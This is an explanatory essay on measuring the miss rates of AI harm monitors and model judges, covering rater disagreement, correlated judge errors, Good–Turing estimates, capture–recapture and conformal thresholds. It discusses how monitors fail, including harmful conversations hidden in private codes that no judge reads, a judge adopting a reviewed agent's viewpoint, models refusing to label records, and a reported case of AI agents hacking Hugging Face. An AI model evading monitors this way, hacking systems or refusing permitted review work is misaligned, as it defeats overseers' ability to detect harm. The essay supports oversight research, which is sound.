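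The largest public collection of such ratings is probably DICES, which contains over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, or nearly 1,900 per conversation. It used large and diverse pools of raters so that researchers could study how views of safety vary between groups. *DICES Dataset* (2023) says that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise caused by careless raters, badly designed tasks or poor items. An evaluator can partly separate the two by giving reviewers the same conversation again a month later. Reviewers who reverse their own labels were probably guessing, while those who repeat them and can point to a clause in the policy probably interpret it differently from other reviewers.

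The usual remedy is a majority vote, which works for careless errors. If each of three reviewers independently gets 10% of labels wrong, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Pinterest compares its model judge with the majority of three human labels before using the judge for a new policy.

When reviewers sincerely disagree, the label depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of qualified reviewers would call a conversation harmful, two randomly chosen panels of three would give it opposite labels 46% of the time.

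A majority vote also hides how much the miss rate depends on contested cases. Imagine that five reviewers vote on the candidate conversations at the chat service, and that the evaluator sorts the conversations by the number of votes for "harmful":

| Votes needed to count as harmful | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 600 | 20 | 3% |
| At least 4 | 780 | 50 | 6% |
| At least 3 (majority) | 900 | 100 | 10% |
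| At least 2 | 1,050 | 250 | 19% |
| At least 1 | 1,200 | 600 | 33% |

Requiring a majority of reviewers to agree gives the familiar miss rate of 10%. But the monitor does very well on harm that everyone recognizes and poorly on harm that only some reviewers see, as one would expect of a monitor trained on clear examples. Reporting a miss rate of "between 3% and 33%, depending on how many of five reviewers must agree" is less convenient than reporting "10%", but more honest.

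Accidental votes can inflate the upper end of such a range. If each of five reviewers mislabeled one harmless conversation in a thousand by accident, about 50,000 of the 10 million conversations a day would receive at least one stray vote. Before counting a lone vote, the evaluator should ask that reviewer to reread the conversation and name the rule it breaks.

Some disputes arise because a rule is badly written. The company can then rewrite the rule, have the reviewers relabel the sample and treat the remaining disagreements as errors. Other disputes are about how cautious the company should be, which statisticians have no special authority to decide.

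### A judge with the monitor's blind spots

Suppose now that the policy is clear and the judge never raises a false alarm. The monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful conversations. The judge recognizes all 80 that the monitor caught but only 6 of the 20 it missed, because the other 14 are in a private code that neither the judge nor the monitor can read. The evaluator therefore counts 86 harmful conversations, 6 of them missed, and reports a miss rate of 6 / 86, or 7%, when the true rate is 20%.

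The judge's recall of 86% is not the cause. A judge that recognized 86% of the catches and 86% of the misses would count 68.8 and 17.2 on average, and 17.2 / 86 is exactly 20%. The bias comes from the difference between the two groups. If $m$ is the true miss rate, $r_m$ is the judge's recall on the monitor's misses and $r_c$ is its recall on the monitor's catches, the evaluator will report

$$\hat m = \frac{m\,r_m}{m\,r_m + (1-m)\,r_c}$$

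Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful cases, and the judge finds 30% of the cases the monitor missed ($r_m = 0.3$) and all of the cases it caught ($r_c = 1$). The judge then finds 6 missed cases and 80 caught ones, so the estimated miss rate is 6/86, or about 7%, when the true rate is 20%. Dividing both counts by the judge's overall recall of 0.86 doesn't change the estimate, because the 0.86 cancels. Having people reread the 86 cases the judge found doesn't help either, since they would correctly confirm all of them.

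To correct the figure, the evaluator needs the judge's recall on the monitor's misses alone. In practice, this means finding some misses by a method that depends on neither model. User complaints, police inquiries and random samples read by people can all supply them. The audit of Ash used the clinicians' random sample, which raised the estimated miss rate from about 15% to about 40%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Overlap was greater between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. If a company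 upgrades both its monitor and its judge, the monitor may therefore miss fewer cases, but the judge may fail to catch a larger share of those misses.

Older results point the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 difficult questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if each model had failed on half of the questions, independent errors would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a single such question. (Some of the 160 may simply have a wrong answer in the key, which would be the evaluators' blind spot rather than the models'.)

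Neither result carries over directly to harm labels. A harm label has only two values, so two judges who are both wrong about a conversation always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same conversations. Still, models that make identical mistakes on questions with up to ten possible answers are unlikely to make independent errors when judging harm.

A judge can also adopt the viewpoint of the agent it is judging. Hall and Thompson quote METR's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them very long, so it used AI models to analyze them. It warned that one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the reviewed agent's point of view without questioning it. Some models refuse to judge, as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did when asked to label the records in Hall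 and Thompson's own tests. If a judge refused only the most alarming items and the evaluator dropped those from the sample, the estimate would leave out the worst misses.

### Inferring the truth from several judges

With three or more judges, an evaluator can estimate everyone's error rates without treating any of them as the truth. Statisticians call these latent-class methods, because the true class of each item (harmful or harmless) is hidden. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It works by repetition:

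1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each judge errs on harmful and on harmless items.
3. Recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method assumes that the judges err independently given the true label. With three judges, the evaluator cannot test this assumption because there are as many unknowns as independent numbers in the data. Three yes-or-no labels form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the base rate and two error rates for each judge. With a fourth judge, there are 15 independent numbers and 9 unknowns, so the evaluator can detect some violations of the assumption.

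A method that assumes the judges err independently cannot detect a blind spot they all share. Suppose that 14 of 100 harmful conversations are in a code that no model can read, and that each of three models independently recognizes 90% of the other 86. The labels will fit the independence assumption almost perfectly, so the method will estimate that there are about 86 harmful conversations and that each model recognizes 90% of the harm, when the true recall is 77%. It will classify the 14 coded conversations as harmless with great confidence because every judge agrees. Adding more models with the same weakness would only increase that confidence.

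Adding similar judges does little for ordinary errors as well. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation $\rho$, then averaging $k$ of them reduces the noise only as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two. (This happens to be the ratio in the title of a paper cited by *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.) The evaluator would gain more from one judge with different information, such as a person who can see the account's earlier conversations and might find the one in which the user explained the code.

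### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Evaluators often score a cheap monitor against a more expensive one, as Anthropic did with self-assessment, its method of having Claude rate each conversation. Zhang and colleagues accurately describe the results at a 1% false alarm rate (78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations) as shares of what a stronger classifier flagged. These shares do not establish recall on actual harm, so the miss rates may not be 22% and 6%.

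The true miss rate could be well above or below 22%. Suppose the stronger classifier detects 80% of harmful conversations and raises no false alarms. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 80%, or 62% of all harmful conversations, plus an unknown share of the 20% that the classifier misses. Self-assessment's miss rate is 18% if it catches all of that 20% and 38% if it catches none. Now suppose the classifier misses nothing, but a fifth of its flags are false alarms, and self-assessment flags none of those. Of 100 conversations the classifier flags, 80 are harmful and self-assessment catches 78 of them, so its miss rate is 2.5%.

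The 1% false alarm rate is also measured against the classifier. If self-assessment flags a real fraud that the classifier missed, that counts as a false alarm. This is a practical concern because self-assessment has already found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

Claude's self-assessments and the classifier's scores may also share some errors. According to an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), Anthropic trained Claude for self-assessment on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A second round of training rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the classifier is another Claude model, some of the agreement between the two may come from imitation. The same account also describes a more encouraging test. Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, and the trained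 model still recognized at least 80% of fraud. Claude had evidently learned to generalize beyond its examples, although the 80% figure also depends on how the fraud was labeled.

Human labels could convert the agreement between the classifier and self-assessment into a miss rate. Reviewers would need to label random samples from four groups: conversations flagged by both systems, only by the classifier, only by self-assessment, and by neither. The first three groups are small enough to label well. The last contains nearly all the traffic and any harm that both systems miss, so it needs as large a sample as any other traffic that a monitor passes.

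### A search through 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a failure that tested a model judge in practice. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

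Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had written for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, known as red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

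The Next Web mentions no sample of the unflagged exchanges. The 92 transcripts that staff read can show how often Sonnet 5 raised a false alarm, but not how much it missed. A contractor who disguised a request well enough to deceive Sonnet 5 would not appear in the results. The search covered only the human side of each conversation, so it might also have missed a contractor whose messages looked innocent but whose replies from Claude did not. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, a reason that does not depend on Sonnet 5's recall.

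A random sample of unflagged exchanges would have given only a loose upper limit on the number of harmful ones, unless it was very large. If staff had read 3,000 and found none harmful, up to 133,000 could still have been harmful. To lower that limit to 1,000, they would have had to read about 400,000 without finding any.

The red-teaming transcripts allow an easier check. Anthropic knew which conversations came from people who had been asked to seek dangerous biological help, so it could have counted how many of those contained a seriously harmful request and what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged. If there were 400, 378 flags would mean a recall of about 95%, but if there were 4,000, Sonnet 5 missed about nine out of ten. Even a high recall would apply only to requests like those red-teamers write, and a contractor who wanted to avoid attention would have had more reason to disguise their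 requests.

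## Estimating how much harm is of kinds nobody has listed

A company bases its list of harms on what its reviewers have already found, so the list probably leaves some kinds out. A random sample of harms gives some idea of how much is missing. If many kinds turned up only once, others probably did not turn up at all. The quantity to estimate is the unseen share, the fraction of all harm that belongs to kinds absent from the evaluator's sample.

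### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose an evaluator has 400 confirmed harms, drawn at random from all the harm at the imaginary chat service, and sorts them into 90 kinds, such as fake-invoice scams or requests for help with stalking. Of these, 28 kinds appear once, 20 twice, 12 three times and 8 four times. If the evaluator sets one harm aside, its kind is missing from the other 399 only if that harm was the sole example, which is true of 28 of the 400. A new harm therefore has about a 7% chance of belonging to a kind that is not in the sample.

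The algebra confirms this. Let $s_k$ be the share of all harm that belongs to kind $k$. A sample of $n$ harms contains no example of that kind with probability $(1-s_k)^n$, so the expected unseen share is

$$E[U] = \sum_k s_k(1-s_k)^n$$

The chance that kind $k$ appears exactly once is $n s_k(1-s_k)^{n-1}$. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear once, then

$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k s_k(1-s_k)^{n-1}$$

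The second sum is the expected unseen share for a sample with one fewer harm, so $f_1/n$ is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. According to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) have since used it to predict that if 20% of the birthdays in a language model's training data appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question several times and estimate the chance that the right answer is one it has not yet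 given. If that chance is too high, they add the label "everything else" to the possible answers. Neither paper deals with harm, and nobody seems to have published a Good–Turing estimate for harm at an AI service.

### How far off the estimate could be

David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved a limit on the error in 2003. In the form that Kalai and colleagues give, the following holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

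$$\left|U - \frac{f_1}{n}\right| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $\gamma$ is 0.05. With 400 harms, the right-hand side is 0.0025 + 0.2533, or about 26 percentage points, so the unseen share could be as high as 33%. With 40,000 harms, the margin shrinks to 2.5 points.

The margin is wide because the bound holds however harm is divided among kinds. Statisticians also have approximate intervals for large samples, and *On Missing Mass Variance* (2021) cites versions from 1982 and 2009. If $f_2$ is the number of kinds that appear twice, a common formula is

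$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1/n)+2f_2}}{n}$$

In the example, the standard error is 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 11%. That is probably closer to the truth than 33%, but the formula is unreliable when few kinds of harm appear once or twice. If none did, it would give a standard error of zero.

Newer estimators may reduce the error a little. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops alternatives to Good–Turing and compares their bias and error on artificial populations with 200 kinds. For harm, though, the larger errors probably come from how people collect and sort the sample.

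### Assuming that the monitor misses every unseen kind

The company can write test cases for the 90 kinds in the sample. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of them, after weighting each kind by how common it is. Nobody can write test cases for a kind they have not thought of, so the cautious assumption is that the monitor misses all harm of those kinds. If $m_L$ is the miss rate on listed kinds, the overall miss rate is at most

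$$m \le (1-U)\,m_L + U$$

| Basis for the unseen share | Unseen share | Worst-case miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | 7% | 16% |
| Approximate upper limit, 400 harms | 11% | 20% |
| McAllester–Ortiz upper limit, 400 harms | 33% | 39% |
| McAllester–Ortiz upper limit, 40,000 harms | 9.5% | 19% |

(The last row assumes that 7% of the larger sample also consists of kinds seen once. All four rows treat the 10% as exact.)

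Even if the monitor caught every test case of the listed kinds of harm, its estimated miss rate would fall only from 39% to 33%, whereas collecting more examples of harm could halve it.

The evaluator does not have to assume the worst case if the company recorded whether the monitor caught each of the 400 harms when it occurred. These harms are a random sample of all harm, so the fraction the monitor missed directly estimates its overall miss rate, including unseen kinds. Once developers have used those harms to improve the monitor, they need a fresh sample, because the monitor may now be much better on listed kinds and no better on the rest.

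### Harms that never enter the sample

*Novel Bernstein-like Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass* (2015) describes the unseen share as a measure of how representative a dataset is, "assuming that it has been sampled according to the true distribution". That condition is hard to meet for harm, because if 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 4 million random conversations to find 400 harmful ones.

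Most of the harms a company already has on record were caught by its monitor, so a calculation based on them estimates the unseen share of caught harm, not of all harm. At the second chat service, 900 of the 1,900 harmful conversations a day are in codes that the monitor cannot read. A sample of 400 catches there could still contain 28 kinds seen once, giving an unseen share of 7% (28/400), when at least 47% of all harm there is of kinds absent from the sample.

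Other sources of confirmed cases also have gaps. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on security flaws that one company had found through outside bounty hunters, hired testers and its own engineers. It warns that each of these channels tends to find some kinds of flaw more than others.

User complaints are incomplete too, but they can set a minimum for the miss rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) gives the rule for content moderation: if a platform correctly removed $T$ items and later confirmed reports of $C$ harmful items it had left up, its recall is at most $T/(T+C)$. With 900 correct removals and 100 confirmed reports, the platform missed at least 10% of harmful items. $T$ has to include correct removals by every team and tool. If another team had correctly removed 500 more items, the minimum would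 be 6.7%, not 10%.

Random sampling doesn't solve the whole problem either, because reviewers can also overlook a private code. Good–Turing can account for unseen kinds of harm only if reviewers would recognize them, and the kinds they wouldn't recognize may be the ones the monitor misses most.

### The effect of sorting harms more finely

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a kind. Taxonomies of harm differ a good deal on this. Waibl and colleagues rejected some because they had several entries for cyberattacks but put assault, drug offenses and harassment into one. Re-sorting the same 400 harms shows how much depends on the choice:

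| How the evaluator sorts the 400 harms | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Estimated unseen share | Worst-case miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories, such as fraud | 11 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Specific schemes, such as fake invoices | 90 | 28 | 7% | 16% |
| Schemes split by the method of disguise | 230 | 120 | 30% | 37% |
| Every conversation as its own kind | 400 | 400 | 100% | 100% |

The harms and the monitor stayed the same, and each row uses the formula correctly. A company that wanted a low figure could get one by merging its categories.

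For this estimate, it is best to group harms that are about equally hard for the monitor to catch. "Fraud" is too broad a group, because a monitor that catches plainly worded fraud may miss fraud in a private code. But a monitor that catches one fake-invoice scam will usually catch the next, so giving every conversation its own group is too narrow. The choice between these extremes is a matter of judgment, so an evaluator should fix the sorting rules before counting and publish the result for at least two levels of detail.

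Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured the effect of finer sorting on real data, though not on harm. They define blind-spot mass as the share of future cases that belong to categories with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data:

$$B(\tau) = \sum_k s_k\,\mathbf{1}\{N_k < \tau\}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of examples of category $k$, and the indicator is 1 if that number is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, this is the unseen share. Pal and colleagues took 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. They sorted the recordings first into 14 activities, then into 44 categories by activity and sensor tilt, and then into 78 categories by adding intensity of movement. Blind-spot mass rose as the sorting became finer.

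Pal and colleagues sorted another set of sensor recordings still more finely, and about 95% of cases fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They got the same 95% for the main diagnoses of 275 hospital admissions, and they see the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning. That conclusion seems too strong, because both figures depend on how finely they divided the categories. Despite the paper's Good–Turing framework, they also calculated their results from the sample frequencies alone, which assign a share of zero to any category that never appeared. The 95% is therefore the share of cases in categories with few examples, and it leaves out unseen categories.

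For harm, it is still worth measuring how many kinds have only a few examples. In the example, 68 of the 90 kinds have fewer than five examples each, and these kinds make up 34% of the sample. Even if the monitor catches all four examples of a kind, its miss rate on that kind could be as high as 53%.

### Discovery curves and harms that change

An evaluator can see how quickly new kinds are turning up by plotting a discovery curve, which shows the number of kinds found against the number of harms examined. The slope at the end of the curve is roughly the Good–Turing estimate. To look further ahead, Good and George Toulmin published a formula in 1956. If the sample grows by a fraction $t$, the expected number of new kinds is

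$$f_1 t - f_2 t^2 + f_3 t^3 - \cdots$$

where $f_3$ is the number of kinds seen three times, and so on. For another 100 harms, $t$ is 0.25, and the formula predicts about 6 new kinds. It becomes erratic for samples more than twice the original size.

Software testers use the same statistics for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. *STADS* treats the behaviors that inputs trigger as an ecologist treats species. The Good–Turing method then estimates the chance that the next input triggers a new behavior. If no input has caused an error so far, the first error would be a new behavior, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes an error. If 50 behaviors appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the estimate would be 1 in 20,000.

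These statistics suit fuzzing much better than they suit harm, because a computer can identify each behavior automatically and easily run a million more inputs. But the estimate applies only to inputs from that fuzzer, and users may send quite different ones.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) suggests that the number of types of language model failure grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. On such a curve, new types become rarer but never stop appearing. According to the paper, existing catalogs of errors give only the final count, and nobody has yet tested the shape of the curve by drawing smaller samples from the same data. A company could run that test on its own records of harm in an afternoon by counting the kinds in random subsets of 100, 200 and 300 cases.

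None of this works if the mixture of harms changes. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyzes an AI system that searches for new knowledge and retrains on what it finds, so that each batch comes from a different source. It shows that Good–Turing describes only the diversity of the current batch, not how much remains undiscovered after all the batches so far. A company that applies Good–Turing to monthly samples of harm can overestimate how much harm is of unlisted kinds, because a kind missing from this month's sample counts as unseen even if the company listed it years ago. It can also underestimate future unlisted harm, because a scam that someone invents next month has no effect on this month's estimate.

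A more direct method is to count how many of this year's harms fall outside last year's list. If 60 of this year's 400 harms come from a new scam and another 10 are of other unlisted kinds, then 17.5% fall outside the list. Next year's share could be different, but a few years of such figures would show how fast the list goes out of date.

### Estimating what two monitors both miss

Capture–recapture does not require the evaluator to sort harms into kinds. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations, and *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains it with fish. A biologist catches seven fish, marks them and puts them back. If 40% of the fish in a second catch have marks, the seven were probably about 40% of the population, so the population is roughly 17 fish.

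Two monitors can take the place of the two catches. Suppose monitor A finds 80 harmful conversations in a batch of traffic, monitor B finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. A found 48 of B's 60, or 80%. If A is equally good at finding the rest, its 80 finds are 80% of all the harm, so the total is 100:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

The two monitors found 92 different conversations between them, so both missed an estimated 8, possibly including some of kinds that nobody has listed.

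The calculation assumes that B is just as likely to find a conversation that A missed as one that A caught. Two AI models will often fail on the same conversations, as they do when they act as judges. In the table below there are always 100 harmful conversations, A always finds 80 and B always finds 60, so A's true miss rate is 20%. Only the overlap differs:

| Found by both | Actually missed by both | Estimated missed by both | Estimated total | A's estimated miss rate |
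|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 120 | 33% |
| 48 | 8 | 8 | 100 | 20% |
| 57 | 17 | 1 | 84 | 5% |

In the last row, the monitors miss the same kinds of harm, which makes A look four times as good as it is. In the first row, they specialize in different harms, which makes A look worse than it is. The evaluator sees only the overlap, so they cannot tell which row applies.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true count was known, by estimating how many actions AI agents had taken from logs that had lost some of their records. Each run replayed recorded sessions of about 330 actions in total. In the main test, Theodoro simultaneously killed and then restarted the two programs that relayed the logs, so both logs tended to lose the same actions. With only those two logs, the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, and the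 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs.

Theodoro then added a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run. The interval now contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. (Another 23 runs had technical faults, most of them probably because the laptop was asleep or low on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300.)

In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final record could not show. The 95% interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the conditions by reviewing how a system produces its logs, because the estimate will not reveal when they fail. For a harm monitor, that means comparing it with a source that fails for different reasons. Fraud reports from banks would be a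 better second list than another language model's flags, if the company could match the reports to conversations.

If the second list has to come from another model, the evaluator can at least allow for some dependence. Theodoro tries this by assuming a maximum odds ratio, $\Gamma$, which is the odds that B finds a conversation A caught divided by the odds that B finds one A missed. The number that both missed is then at most

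$$\Gamma \times \frac{(\text{found only by A}) \times (\text{found only by B})}{\text{found by both}}$$

With 48 shared finds and a $\Gamma$ of 2, the 8 conversations become 16 and A's miss rate could be as high as 26%. But with 57 shared finds, $\Gamma$ would have to be 14 for the upper limit to reach A's true miss rate, and the data give no reason to choose that value.

False alarms instead raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) measured this effect on a computer-checked mathematics project with 88,003 known uses of its definitions. A text search made some false matches, which lengthened the second list without adding to the overlap, so the estimates were 14% to 22% too high. If B's list contained 15 false alarms on top of its 60 real finds, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 125. People should therefore confirm every find before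 counting the overlap.

Theodoro mentions two earlier uses of capture–recapture on language model output, neither of which measured a harm monitor. One estimated how complete an AI security audit was. The other estimated how many labeling errors a group of AI judges had missed, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

### Removing a kind of harm from the training data

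The worst-case calculation assumes that a monitor misses every harm of an unlisted kind, which is usually too pessimistic. Developers can test this assumption by removing all examples of one kind of harm from the training data, retraining the monitor and measuring its miss rate on that kind. Unlike the methods above, this one has been tried on AI harm several times.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data of a small monitor. They report F1 scores, which combine recall and precision:

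| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

On three topics the monitor did about as well as before, but it did worse on copyright. If every copyright test prompt was harmful, the miss rate on that topic more than doubled, from about 23% to about 55%.

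Performance on copyright probably dropped most because the remaining topics had little in common with it. By contrast, the training data still included a separate category for harm caused by misinformation, so the monitor was trained on many examples similar to "false or misleading information". A test like this is informative only if developers also remove closely related topics from the training data.

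A held-out topic can also be too easy because its prompts share a style with the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets, withholding one at a time. It measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher in ordinary testing, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both the training and test sets, than in testing on withheld datasets. Part of the reason may be that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Islam and Surdeanu's held-out topics came from the same dataset as their training prompts, so their monitor may do worse on real messages about an unfamiliar harm.

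Some tests give the monitor a description of the new kind of harm. *SafeVision* (2025) tested image monitors on eight categories absent from its own training data, including gambling and cults. General-purpose models and SafeVision's monitor did well, while two other specialized monitors did poorly. But every model received a written policy and four examples, so the test measured how quickly a company could cover a new harm once somebody had noticed it. A monitor has no such policy or examples for harm that nobody has noticed. *RSafe* (2025) gives an example in which ShieldGemma, a monitor trained on four categories of harm, failed to flag a message about planning a crime, which fell outside those categories.

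An evaluator can replace the 100% miss rate assumed in the worst case with a held-out miss rate. If the monitor misses 55% of unseen kinds, as Islam and Surdeanu's may have done with copyright, the overall miss rate falls from 16% to 13% at the Good–Turing estimate, and from 39% to 25% at the McAllester–Ortiz limit. However, developers can only hold out kinds that somebody has listed, and people tend to list the recognizable ones first, so the unlisted kinds may well be harder to detect.

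The 28 harms that were the only examples of their kind are a better guide, if the company recorded how the monitor handled them before anyone trained it on them. By the Good–Turing argument, the miss rate on those 28 approximates the miss rate on unseen kinds. If the monitor missed 12 of them, it probably misses about 43% of harms of unseen kinds, and its overall miss rate would be about 12%. With only 28 cases, the true rate for unseen kinds could be anywhere from about 25% to 63%. The estimate also leaves out every harm that the reviewers did not recognize.

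## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A harm monitor typically gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold, but a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. An evaluator can give the scores meaning by checking how the monitor scores items that reviewers have confirmed as harmful. The evaluator then picks a target miss rate, such as 1%, and looks for the threshold that achieves it.

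### The conformal rule

The evaluator needs a calibration set, a random sample of harmful items that the developers did not use to train the monitor. Suppose it contains 99 conversations. The evaluator sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores, so the monitor flags them all.

The monitor will miss the next harmful conversation only if that conversation scores lower than all 99. If it comes from the same source as the others, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 100. The argument requires only exchangeability, the assumption that test conversations and future ones could be shuffled together without changing their statistics, so it holds regardless of how the monitor works or how good it is.

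Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, turned this idea into a general rule. If the monitor misses $k$ of $n$ calibration items at some threshold, and $\alpha$ is the target, the evaluator uses the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the future item as a miss. For a 1% target, $n$ must therefore be at least 99, even with no misses. With 199 examples, the rule allows one miss. With fewer than 99, no threshold satisfies the rule, so the evaluator has to flag everything.

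The rule also works with graded losses, where some misses count more than others. The largest possible loss, $B$, replaces the 1, and $k$ becomes the total loss on the calibration set. A company that counts a missed bomb plot as 20 ordinary misses would need at least 1,999 calibration examples to keep the average loss per harmful item below 0.01.

Lowering the threshold must never turn a catch into a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the true loss can be close to its maximum whatever the target. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the condition lets a search move from aggressive settings to conservative ones and stop at the first that qualifies. A chat monitor with a single score always meets the condition, but an agent monitor may not, because a flag changes what the agent does next. When the Claude Code monitor blocks a command, the agent looks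 for another path, and a lower threshold could occasionally push it toward a harmful command that the monitor misses.

### An average guarantee and a 95% guarantee

The 1-in-100 figure is an average over both the calibration data and the future item, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. If a thousand companies each drew their own 99 examples and applied the rule, their monitors would miss about 1% of harm on average. But some companies would draw 99 easy examples and set their thresholds too high. About 37% would have a true miss rate above 1%, and about 5% would have one above 3%.

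Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same spread when they calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but the measured rate was probably above 10% in nearly half the splits.

A company that calibrates once wants to know about its own threshold. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a stricter rule for this purpose. The evaluator calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate at each threshold, then uses the highest threshold at which that limit is below the target and stays below it at every lower threshold. For a yes-or-no loss such as a miss, they recommend the exact binomial limit. If the monitor misses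 none of $n$ examples, a 1% target with 95% confidence requires

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which first holds at $n = 299$. This is the same arithmetic as the engineers' test with 300 injected faults. Allowing for some misses raises both minimums:

| Misses in the calibration set | Examples needed for a 1% average | Examples needed for 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 199 | 473 |
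| 2 | 299 | 628 |

Under either rule, the guarantee holds even if the monitor is poor, and the monitor can be trained on any data. Only the calibration set has to resemble the harm the monitor will be used to detect.

That requirement makes 299 examples hard to collect. At the imaginary chat service, where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 3 million random conversations to find them. Harmful conversations that the monitor has already caught are not a valid substitute, because they all scored above the current threshold. An evaluator who used 299 of them would find no misses and report with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

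### What a tighter target does to false alarms

Both rules limit misses only. How many false alarms a target costs depends on how well the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones.

Assume that the imaginary monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless conversations and one for harmful ones, placed so that a 10% miss rate goes with a 0.1% false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold then has this effect:

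| True miss rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 32,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 204,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 1% would catch another 90 harmful conversations a day but add about 194,000 false alarms.

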